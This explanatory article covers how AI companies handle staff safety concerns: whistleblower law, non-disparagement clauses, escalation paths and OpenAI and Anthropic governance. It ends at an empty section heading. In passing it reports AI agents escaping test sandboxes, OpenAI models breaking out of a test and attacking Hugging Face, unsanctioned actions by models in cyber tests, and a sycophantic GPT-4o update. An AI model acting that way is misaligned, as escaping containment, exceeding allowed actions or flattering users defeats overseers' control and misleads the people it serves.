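# How AI companies handle safety concerns from their own staff: escalation, whistleblowing and non-disparagement clauses

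## Why staff warnings matter and the routes they can take

Frontier AI companies are the few that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their employees test models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and use them all day, and some come to believe that a model is unsafe or that colleagues have skipped a precaution. If they raise these concerns, the response and any consequences they face depend on company policy, their employment contracts and the law.

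In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, drew wide attention to the subject with an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that AI companies know a great deal about what their systems can do and how adequate their safeguards are, but have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell civil society. They argued that until governments oversee the companies effectively, staff are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. Legislators have acted since then, notably in California, where SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) became law in September 2025. The argument still largely holds, because so much of what matters happens before any release.

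### What outsiders cannot see

When a company releases a model, customers complain about it, academics and competitors study it, and journalists write about it. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a model used only inside the company produces no such public evidence, so regulators cannot reliably find out for themselves which systems exist, what they can do or how the company uses them. In nuclear power, by contrast, US government inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data. Internal AI models often run with fewer safeguards than public ones. Some are "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and a company may let them change its experimental code or launch training runs.

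For example, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic stated in an August risk report that it used its "Model 2" heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and had no plans to release it. It also admitted that it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability. Outsiders know this because Anthropic published it. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in internal use, but Kwon and Casper note that the summaries don't include the underlying test data and that the law provides no independent check on them.

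Three months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) gave a darker account, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones, and said that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company might hold back models even if doing so hurt the company, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The sources are anonymous, and readers outside the two companies cannot check their claims.

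Shortened tests are even harder to spot, because a published result can look the same whether the testers had months or days. In April 2025 insiders told journalists that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days, and had run tests on earlier versions than the ones it released. *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* (2026) includes this among 22 cases collected by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders. AIWI worked from public sources and did not ask the companies to corroborate them.

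Security is much the same. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, found it unclear whether leading developers follow several known practices for protecting weights, including access controls and the detection of insider threats. They also cite a 2024 transparency index on which major developers averaged 47% for openness about risks and 31% for openness about safeguards.

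Employees can fill some of these gaps because they are inside the company. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites earlier research showing that whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, while internal audits uncover only 16.5%. These figures are a loose guide to AI, because fraud leaves accounts that an investigator can review, while a researcher's judgement that a model is too dangerous may leave little record. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that in at least 90% of cases the whistleblowers were employees of the organisation at fault.

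Working inside a company doesn't guarantee that staff will see a problem early. In 2026 several companies reported that AI agents had escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them during tests. Dan Shipper, chief executive of the company Every, told Axios that researchers were worried because the problem had turned out to be older and more widespread than they first thought (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). His account is second-hand, but it is a reminder that staff, too, work out problems from partial information.

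### What the companies have to protect

AI companies have good reasons for some of their secrecy. Their training methods would be very valuable to a rival, and their model weights to a rival or a foreign intelligence service. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff by Kodama and Chen (2026), explains that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to defend their models against insiders as well as outside attackers. Companies therefore have to monitor their own staff, and an employee who copies files to show a journalist looks, at first, much like one who copies them for a competitor.

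Companies also have to keep operating while they handle staff concerns. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (2025) grants that executives rightly fear becoming unable to manage, or giving staff licence to release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. Worried employees disagree with one another, too. Some of the insiders Mills describes think researchers can solve the problem of controlling the most advanced models, while others want companies to stop training new ones altogether. No decision could satisfy both groups, and a company that reopened every decision for as long as someone dissented would get little done. Sometimes the dissenter lacks relevant information. For example, an engineer who sees one team drop a test may not know that another team ran it.

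These arguments do not justify silence about everything. Bommasani and colleagues observe that a company loses little by publishing what its competitors already know, and that it can share more sensitive material with a government in confidence, provided the government keeps it secure. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* accepts that companies may protect trade secrets and that staff should first use a confidential process, once an adequate one exists. The remaining dispute is narrower than the public quarrels suggest, and is mostly about whether such a process exists and who decides that it has failed.

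### The basic terms

Escalation means passing a concern to someone with the power to act on it, and most of it is routine. Whistleblowing is when an insider discloses wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the organisation, so a formal report to one's own company can count. A protected disclosure is a report that an employer cannot legally punish someone for making.

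Such punishment is retaliation, even if it stops short of dismissal. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, also enforces a number of whistleblower laws. Its definition of retaliation covers any action that would dissuade a reasonable employee from raising a concern. Its examples range from firing and demotion to mockery, false accusations of poor performance and exclusion from important meetings. The milder forms are hard to prove because the employer can offer an innocent explanation for each.

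Dismissal is hard to contest for a different reason. Every US state except Montana allows at-will employment, under which either side may end the job at any time for any reason that is not illegal, according to the US government's *Termination guidance for employers* (2025). Retaliation for reporting illegal or unsafe practices is an illegal reason, but an at-will employer need not state its reason, so the employee may have to work out what it was. This is part of why OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 caused such argument. *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that the company later described the reason as a breach of trust.

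Two kinds of contract terms restrict what staff may say. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids sharing confidential information. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even if it reveals nothing confidential. The law firm Mintz (2025) notes that people confuse disparagement with defamation, which requires a false statement. A true statement can still breach a non-disparagement clause.

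These terms have force because employees can lose money under them. AI companies pay their staff largely in equity, meaning shares or share-like units, which employees earn in instalments by staying. This is called vesting, which Holloway's *Definition of vesting* describes as gaining full legal rights to something. Based on self-reported figures, Ganz and Koch put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. Employees who leave forfeit any equity that has not yet vested. A contract can put even vested equity, which they have already earned, at risk, and AIWI records that OpenAI's former exit agreements did this.

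### Three kinds of concern

The rules treat a warning differently according to what, if anything, the company has broken.

The simplest case is a breach of law, such as a false statement about catastrophic risk in a document that SB 53 requires. Whistleblower statutes developed to deal with lawbreaking. California law protects any employee from retaliation for reporting a violation to a government agency, or to a superior or colleague able to correct it, if the employee had reasonable cause to believe the violation occurred.

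Staff may also report breaches of the company's own safety framework, its published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that releasing a model in violation of such a policy might not break any law. California's SB 53 changed that for developers with revenue above $500 million, which must now publish a framework and follow it. Kodama and Chen explain that each failure to comply can bring a fine of up to $1 million. An employee in California who reports a breach of the framework may therefore also be reporting a violation of the law. Companies still write their own frameworks, however, and vague commitments are hard to violate.

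The hardest case is a danger that involves no broken rule. A model may pass every test the framework prescribes and still alarm the people who work with it, perhaps because the tests no longer measure anything useful. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* centred on this gap, because ordinary protections cover illegal activity and much of what worried the signatories was legal. SB 53 fills part of the gap. Employees whose work includes assessing or managing risk may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to over a billion dollars in damage. Ganz and Koch object that the statute also lists the particular ways the harm must come about, so a danger nobody foresaw could fall outside it. An employee who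 thinks the whole enterprise is moving too fast has no specific danger to report and therefore little protection.

### Where a concern can go

*Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* distinguishes three levels of recipient for staff warnings: the employer, a government body and the public. Within the company, staff can choose among several people or bodies. Outside evaluators don't fit neatly into any of the three levels.

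Most concerns start with **a manager**, who can rerun a test, fix a fault or take the matter higher, but can seldom hold back a release alone. The risk at this stage is mostly subtle retaliation, since the manager also has a say in promotions and pay. Safety researchers report dangers as part of their job, and Ganz and Koch warn that employers in some states can argue that such "duty speech" is therefore not legally protected. California's general whistleblower statute rules out that argument.

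**A safety committee** reviews the evidence on a model before the company takes the next step with it. Depending on its mandate, the committee can ask for more tests, recommend a delay or impose one. Anyone who objects usually does so by name, in front of colleagues whose work the objection may delay.

**A formal reporting channel** sets off an investigation. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for staff who work on risk, and to give the person who reported monthly updates on the inquiry. How much an investigator can do depends on who they report to. Transformer criticised OpenAI in 2025 for running its channels through the legal team, which would have to defend the company. Anonymity also protects staff less when only a few people knew the fact in the report. Most of the frontier-company insiders AIWI surveyed did not know whether their employer had a whistleblowing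 policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*.

**The board** can overrule or replace the chief executive. The argument for letting staff contact it directly is that it depends on management for most of what it knows. An employee who does so bypasses everyone who sets their pay, so the 2024 letter called for a verifiably anonymous route.

**A regulator** can investigate and, where the law allows, impose fines. Employees in California may report to the state's attorney general or a federal authority, and the European AI Office takes reports through an online tool. Employees are usually best protected when they report to a regulator, provided the statute covers their report, and Kodama and Chen suggest seeing a lawyer first. This protection is weaker for the many foreign employees whose visas depend on their jobs, because they may have to leave the country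 before a court hears their case. The regulator also needs staff who can judge whether a technical warning is sound.

**An outside evaluator** has staff who test models for dangerous abilities, and the EU's Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with a new model before release. Axios reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests. But a private evaluator cannot stop a release, and its contract may restrict what it can publish. SB 53 also does not include private evaluators among the recipients it names, so an employee who gives one confidential material may have only the NDA's exceptions to rely on. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders ask independent experts a question without revealing anything confidential.

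**The public** has no power over a training run but can affect a company's reputation. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left in the autumn of 2026 and wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company "has thrived by trial and error". Wiblin thinks such criticism works partly because companies worry about being able to hire and keep talented people. In all six named cases that AIWI collected, the insider had tried internal channels first, and some change at the company followed the disclosure. However, AIWI chose its cases from more than seventy, and a warning that changed nothing is less likely to become known.

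Employees also have the least protection when they go public. International good practice is to protect public disclosure when the danger is grave or the company has long ignored the problem, but Ganz and Koch call such protection unprecedented in the United States and do not recommend that legislators pursue it. Talking to a journalist anonymously reduces the risk but does not remove it. According to AIWI, insiders disclosed in February 2026 that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT that compared news stories based on leaks with internal messages and documents to work out which employees had had access to the information.

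## Who can stop a model, and how a concern reaches them

Before taking a concern outside the company, staff can try to get it to someone with stop authority, meaning the recognised power to delay or halt a training run, an internal use or a release. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive normally has that power. The companies differ in who advises the chief executive and in whether anyone could hold back a model against the chief executive's wishes.

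### OpenAI's chain of decision

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), evaluation teams run automated tests on every covered model before deployment and put the results into a Capabilities Report. A Safeguards Report describes the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

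Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from across the company. The SAG judges whether the model has crossed one of two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability significantly increases existing risks and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model with "Critical" capability creates a new kind of threat and needs adequate safeguards even during development. The SAG can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones.

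The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the SAG, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". There is a reasonable case for this, since an advisory group that could block a model by not finishing its review would have a veto without being accountable for it. But leadership also appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. The SAG's independence therefore depends on the chief executive.

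OpenAI commits to documenting the decisions and reasoning of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. An employee who suspects that a team dropped a test can therefore check before accusing anyone.

The source of the SAG's evidence was disputed in August 2026. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Nobody disputes that different people now lead on different risks. TNW is concerned that no single team sees all the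 risks together, but it also argues that warnings can pile up unread in a central team and that specialists who sit with the engineers are closer to the models. If the leaders do all report to the head of safety, the SAG should still hear from people outside the product teams. Dangers that cross categories are harder to handle, such as a model that hacks its way out of a test and then works on improving itself.

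In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI must write down why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make that reasoning invalid. The document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for who decides. It covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, but covers internal models only "in some cases", for the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

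Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and advocates critical of OpenAI's restructuring, calls the new Frontier Governance Framework a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. The new framework leaves out the commitment to stop development at Critical capability and the SAG's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards. These omissions matter because California can fine OpenAI for breaking the new framework, while the old one is largely voluntary. The two frameworks differ less on outside input than the critics suggest. The new one says only that OpenAI "may" seek it, but the old one also promises outside testing only where OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it.

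The Critical threshold was first put to a real test that summer. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model. The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it had not yet specified any. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, while some Astra training continued under stricter security. Not For Private Gain reports that the largest run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was Critical.

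The critics say OpenAI was improvising its safeguards when it needed them. By then, OpenAI had accepted that the framework needed work, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of it dated to 2023. OpenAI did pause, and says that doing so was expensive. But because it had no written standard for Critical models, executives had to work out what "halt" meant as they went along.

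Since then OpenAI has put checkpoints earlier in a model's development. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release. These determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG, so its involvement is apparently optional.

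### The committee above OpenAI's leadership

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can overrule the chief executive on safety. Its position became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission in its charter, controlled by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change, with conditions. The SSC is part of the Foundation's board and can require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a release. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

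In an interview for 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, the attorney Tyler Whitmer, who co-wrote the critics' report, said that California's memorandum with OpenAI is legally binding. 80,000 Hours adds that the attorneys general have a right to regular meetings with the Foundation's board and with senior staff. The SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, though he has "full observation rights" at the company's board meetings (Fortune, 2025). The Foundation had a year to have at least one more director who stays off the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

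Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data. He recalled no pushback. His testimony is good evidence that someone other than management can delay a model at OpenAI, although he chairs the committee and did not specify which models were delayed or why.

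It is less clear whether the SSC could stop a training run or an internal use. The published terms mention releases. Not For Private Gain explains that the committee also has a contractual right to approve company actions on safety and security, but OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders do not know which actions this right covers. The critics also found no sign that the committee's part-time members have their own staff. Without staff, the members rely on the company to tell them when something has gone wrong.

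The alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026, which improved its expertise. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Two months later, California sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the company's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

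### Anthropic

Anthropic puts one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), in charge of compliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy. The teams that test models supply the evidence. Under the 2025 version of the policy, the RSO and the chief executive decided together whether a model had crossed a capability threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate. They shared the evidence and their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead.

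Version 3, from February 2026, kept the RSO but changed the commitments there are to enforce. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3 dropped the commitment to do so regardless of competitors, because Anthropic argued that a careful developer who stops alone may leave the lead to less careful ones. It separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The main written record is now a regular risk report, such as the August one that discussed "Model 2". Employees have more published reasoning to compare with what they see at work, but fewer fixed commitments that they can show the company has broken.

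Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) can be close to the work under review. Jared Kaplan, who took the post in 2024, was also the company's chief science officer. A person with both roles understands the evidence and has the standing to delay a launch, but is also judging research they help lead.

Anthropic's board can overrule both executives. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the directors but cannot halt a model itself. If the trustees lost confidence in management, they would have to act through those directors, which would be slow if a launch were only a week away.

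### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind relies on committees. Its teams test for early signs that a model is approaching a "critical capability level", then prepare a plan or a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough for a particular use. Its 2025 frameworks leave approval to the appropriate governance bodies and name several possibilities, including an AGI Safety Council. An employee cannot tell from the frameworks which body would decide about a given model, or what happens if two of them disagree. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Google DeepMind gives no outside trust or non-profit a say.

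Meta's and xAI's 2025 frameworks both leave final decisions to management. Meta's gives them to senior leaders and commits the company to stop developing a model that reaches its critical threshold if it cannot reduce the risk. xAI's provides for "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers and for shutting a system down in an emergency.

A chief executive could ignore some of these powers much more easily than others:

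| Power | What it rests on | Who could enforce or remove it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SAG advises on safeguards | Voluntary company framework | Leadership can decide without it |
| OpenAI's SSC can halt a release | Binding memorandum with California, and an unpublished contract | California's attorney general can enforce the memorandum |
| OpenAI must follow its Frontier Governance Framework | SB 53 | California can seek fines, but OpenAI can amend the framework |
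| Anthropic's RSO oversees compliance | Company policy | The board can change the policy |
| Anthropic's Trust can elect most directors | Company charter and a special class of shares | A large supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers |
| Google DeepMind's councils approve safety cases | Company policy | Management can change the policy |

The power to stop a model, even when it is binding, is of little use to people who don't know when to use it. Boards in other industries have the same problem, and many employ their own investigators.

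### Three lines of defence

Most listed companies, especially banks, divide responsibility for risk among three groups, long known as the three lines of defence. The people who build and sell the product form the first line and remain responsible for its risks. Specialists in areas such as compliance and security form the second line, and they help and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether everyone else's risk management works and reports to the board rather than to management.

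Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that AI companies should copy this. Dangerous abilities can appear in a model without anyone noticing, so a company may follow its procedures faithfully and still miss them. Auditors could find practices that do not work and give the board a more accurate picture of the risk than management does. Schuett also suggests them as a contact point for whistleblowers. At OpenAI, they would give the SSC a source of facts independent of the executives it oversees, which it seems to lack.

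Schuett concedes that internal audit adds friction. Every check takes time from people who could be testing or fixing models, and the delay matters to a company racing its competitors. Auditors can also lose their independence from management, since they work in the same building and may hope for a career at the company. Having auditors report to the board helps, particularly if the board also sets the chief auditor's pay, but it does not remove the social pressure.

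Another difficulty is that few auditors have the expertise to tell whether a test underestimates what a model can do. But an auditor with no background in machine learning can still find a required test that never ran by comparing the list of required tests with the computer logs.

The evidence for internal audit comes from ordinary companies. Schuett cites studies that link it to stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. These are associations, and they may arise because well-run companies are more willing to pay for auditors.

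### How companies scored on governance

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) measured how much of this was covered in AI companies' published frameworks. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and gave quotations and reasons for each score so that others could check it. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

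The governance criteria covered decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, transparency and risk culture, which included whether staff can speak up. The median governance score was 20%, while a company that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 75%. This was the largest such gap in any part of the assessment. It is fairly damning, because governance needs no scientific breakthrough and most companies could do far better by copying what a competitor already does.

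Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive risk officer because of its RSO. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 scored 25%, and the median was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found that many frameworks use phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing development, and do not make clear who has the final decision or a veto. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the 2025 version, praised the attention to misaligned models in internal use, but similarly objected that OpenAI generally did not specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

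The scores describe documents, and a company may do better or worse in practice. This matters most for speak-up culture, since a company can publish an excellent policy and still have staff who are afraid to speak up. The researchers scored only whether a commitment was present, not its quality, and they acknowledge that scoring involved judgement. Their benchmark comes from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study, so a low score partly measures how far a company is from the group's own ideal. The study also predates version 3 of Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.

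### What makes an escalation path work

An escalation path should begin with a defined trigger, an event that obliges people to escalate whether or not they feel confident. Under a rule such as "escalate if a required test has no recorded result", a junior engineer doesn't have to decide whether a worry is serious enough, as they would if told only to "raise any concerns".

OpenAI built an unusually clear escalation path after its models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Automated monitors now watch frontier models for signs of unauthorised access and similar behaviour. OpenAI says the safety, security and research teams are paged when a critical security boundary has likely been breached. It expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese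 technology news site IT之家, reports that a "Control Room" system can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command.

OpenAI has published no equally definite process for concerns raised by a person. The Frontier Governance Framework lists "employee escalation" among the ways the company may detect an incident, and leaves what follows to an internal response plan. The Preparedness Framework has a fast track to the SAG for risks that develop rapidly, but sets no time limit. Some of this difference makes sense, because an employee's worry can be vague or mistaken, and a rule that stopped work for every unanswered complaint would give every employee a veto. A deadline for a reasoned answer would disrupt work much less, and the company could keep the automatic pause for cases where required safety evidence is missing.

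Concerns should go to a named person or post, so that nobody can assume that someone else is dealing with them. Anthropic's RSO is a good example. But a single recipient may have approved the decision in question, so staff also need a way to reach someone who does not report to a conflicted manager. The SSC could receive such concerns at OpenAI, and the board could do so at Anthropic. Staff need to know the rules for using this route before they need it. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 wrote to the SSC and the SAG afterwards. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, asked for clear procedures on working with outside safety organisations.

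Recorded dissent means that a written objection goes to the decision-maker along with the recommendation. Without it, a five-to-four split can look like agreement to the chief executive. OpenAI documents what its Safety Advisory Group decided and why, but its framework does not require the group to pass on a minority view. A written objection also protects dissenters, who can later prove what they warned about and when. Companies may dislike such records because a court can demand them.

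An escalation path must end with someone who can stop the model, and it helps to settle in advance what happens while that person decides. If the model stays in use until someone proves it dangerous, delay favours those who want to keep using it. OpenAI put the burden of proof on them instead with its 30-minute rule.

### A skipped test at two companies

In a hypothetical case, an engineer is using a new coding agent that her company has given to several hundred staff. She notices in the launch record that the result of a required test, on whether the agent evades monitoring, comes from an earlier version of the model, and nobody seems to have run the test on the current one.

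At OpenAI she would first have to find out whether the rules cover the agent. The Preparedness Framework applies to agents used only internally if they represent a substantial increase in capability, and the SAG decides doubtful cases. She can ask for the summary of test results, which may show that another team ran the test. If it didn't, she can use the company's formal reporting policy or tell her manager, who can take the matter to the SAG. The SAG can recommend that OpenAI suspend the agent until someone runs the test. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and the SSC can review the decision if it learns of the matter.

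Two things weaken her position. First, the Frontier Governance Framework covers internal models only in some cases, so the skipped test may break OpenAI's own rules without breaking the framework that California enforces. Second, no published deadline applies to her report. If an automated monitor had flagged the same agent for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the teams would have had half an hour to clear or pause it.

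At Anthropic she could go straight to the RSO, who receives reports about breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The RSO could have the test run that afternoon, and is senior enough to get the agent withdrawn in the meantime. But she would find it hard to show that there was a breach. If a team's launch checklist required the test and the policy did not, the RSO could fairly treat the omission as a mistake to correct and not report it to the board. If the RSO had personally approved the launch, she would need to reach a director, and would have to decide whether one missing test was worth going over the head of one of the most senior people in the company.

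## What happened to warnings raised inside AI companies

Most public information about warnings raised inside AI companies concerns OpenAI and comes from leaks, lawsuits and the company's own incident reports. Some concerns never reached anyone with the authority to stop the work, while others reached the person in charge, who went ahead anyway. In several incidents in 2026, staff saw that something was wrong but nobody had a clear duty to act.

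### What OpenAI's board did not hear

OpenAI's board could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but relied on him for much of its information about the company. Helen Toner, a director until November 2023, told the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said that Altman had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not judge how well those processes worked.

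Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), describes two cases involving a joint OpenAI and Microsoft safety board that was supposed to approve releases. In late 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found approval for only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and a director learned of this only by chance, when an employee brought it up in a corridor.

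In autumn 2023, two senior OpenAI executives took their concerns to the independent directors. One was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member. In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he testified that he had written a 52-page memo at the directors' request, accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, and had sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He also testified that much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of it with the people involved.

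OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'reckless' race for dominance* (2024) recounts that OpenAI rebuilt the board with new members. The directors had the formal power to remove the chief executive, but they could not make his removal last when nearly the whole staff opposed it.

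People still disagree about whether this was a dispute over safety. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for OpenAI and concluded in March 2024 that the directors had lost trust in Altman, and had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), lawyers for a ChatGPT user assert that the board fired Altman over safety concerns. The two accounts overlap if Toner is right. The directors may not have thought any particular model dangerous, but they could not have relied on what Altman told them about safety, and would have struggled to recognise a dangerous model. Musk's lawsuit did not settle the matter because, according to The Sacramento Bee (2026), the jury rejected it for being filed too late.

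### Warnings that leaders overruled

The complaints of 2024 were mostly about decisions leaders had made knowingly. In July 2023, OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems more capable than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received it. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, resigned that month. He wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, that he had disagreed with the leadership for some time, and that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". In June, OpenAI responded to the wider complaints from insiders by saying it was proud of its safety record and welcomed rigorous debate.

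Staff also complained about the testing of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The Washington Post reported two months later that the safety team had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a launch date leaders had already chosen. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for staff. In a June 2026 lawsuit, Florida's attorney general alleged that Altman personally overruled safety staff to launch before Google, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. No court has tested the claim, and it may partly rest on the same press reports. Knowing who asked for more time and what answer they got would help show whether Altman rejected a specific warning or just set a very tight deadline.

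Before OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They had no measurements to support their concern, which made it easy to overrule. The formal evaluations looked good and users in a trial liked the new version, so OpenAI released it. The updated model flattered people and encouraged their worst impulses, and the company withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that launching the update was the wrong call and promised to let such problems block a launch in future.

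### The Tumbler Ridge debate

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated review flagged a user who had described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that about a dozen employees debated what to do, and that some urged leaders to alert the Canadian police. The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account. In February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

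OpenAI said that in 2025 the conversations had not met its threshold for contacting the police, a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. It added that involving the police needlessly can distress people and invade their privacy. After the shooting, OpenAI loosened its criteria and told the Canadian government that it would have reported the account under the new ones. British Columbia has since sued, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the activity (Gulf News, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

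Much of the escalation worked here. The software flagged the conversations, people read them, and the disagreement reached leaders with the power to act. The leaders then applied a rule that was too strict for this case. It is harder to say whether the rule was unreasonable at the time, because that depends on how many other users had written similar things and never hurt anyone. Only OpenAI would know roughly how many such users it had flagged.

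The staff who disagreed also had no obvious place to take their concerns next. An employee who called the police on their own would have disclosed a user's private conversations against the company's decision. A second review by someone not involved in the original decision would have given them another option, though a reviewer applying the same threshold might well have reached the same answer.

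### The Hugging Face breach

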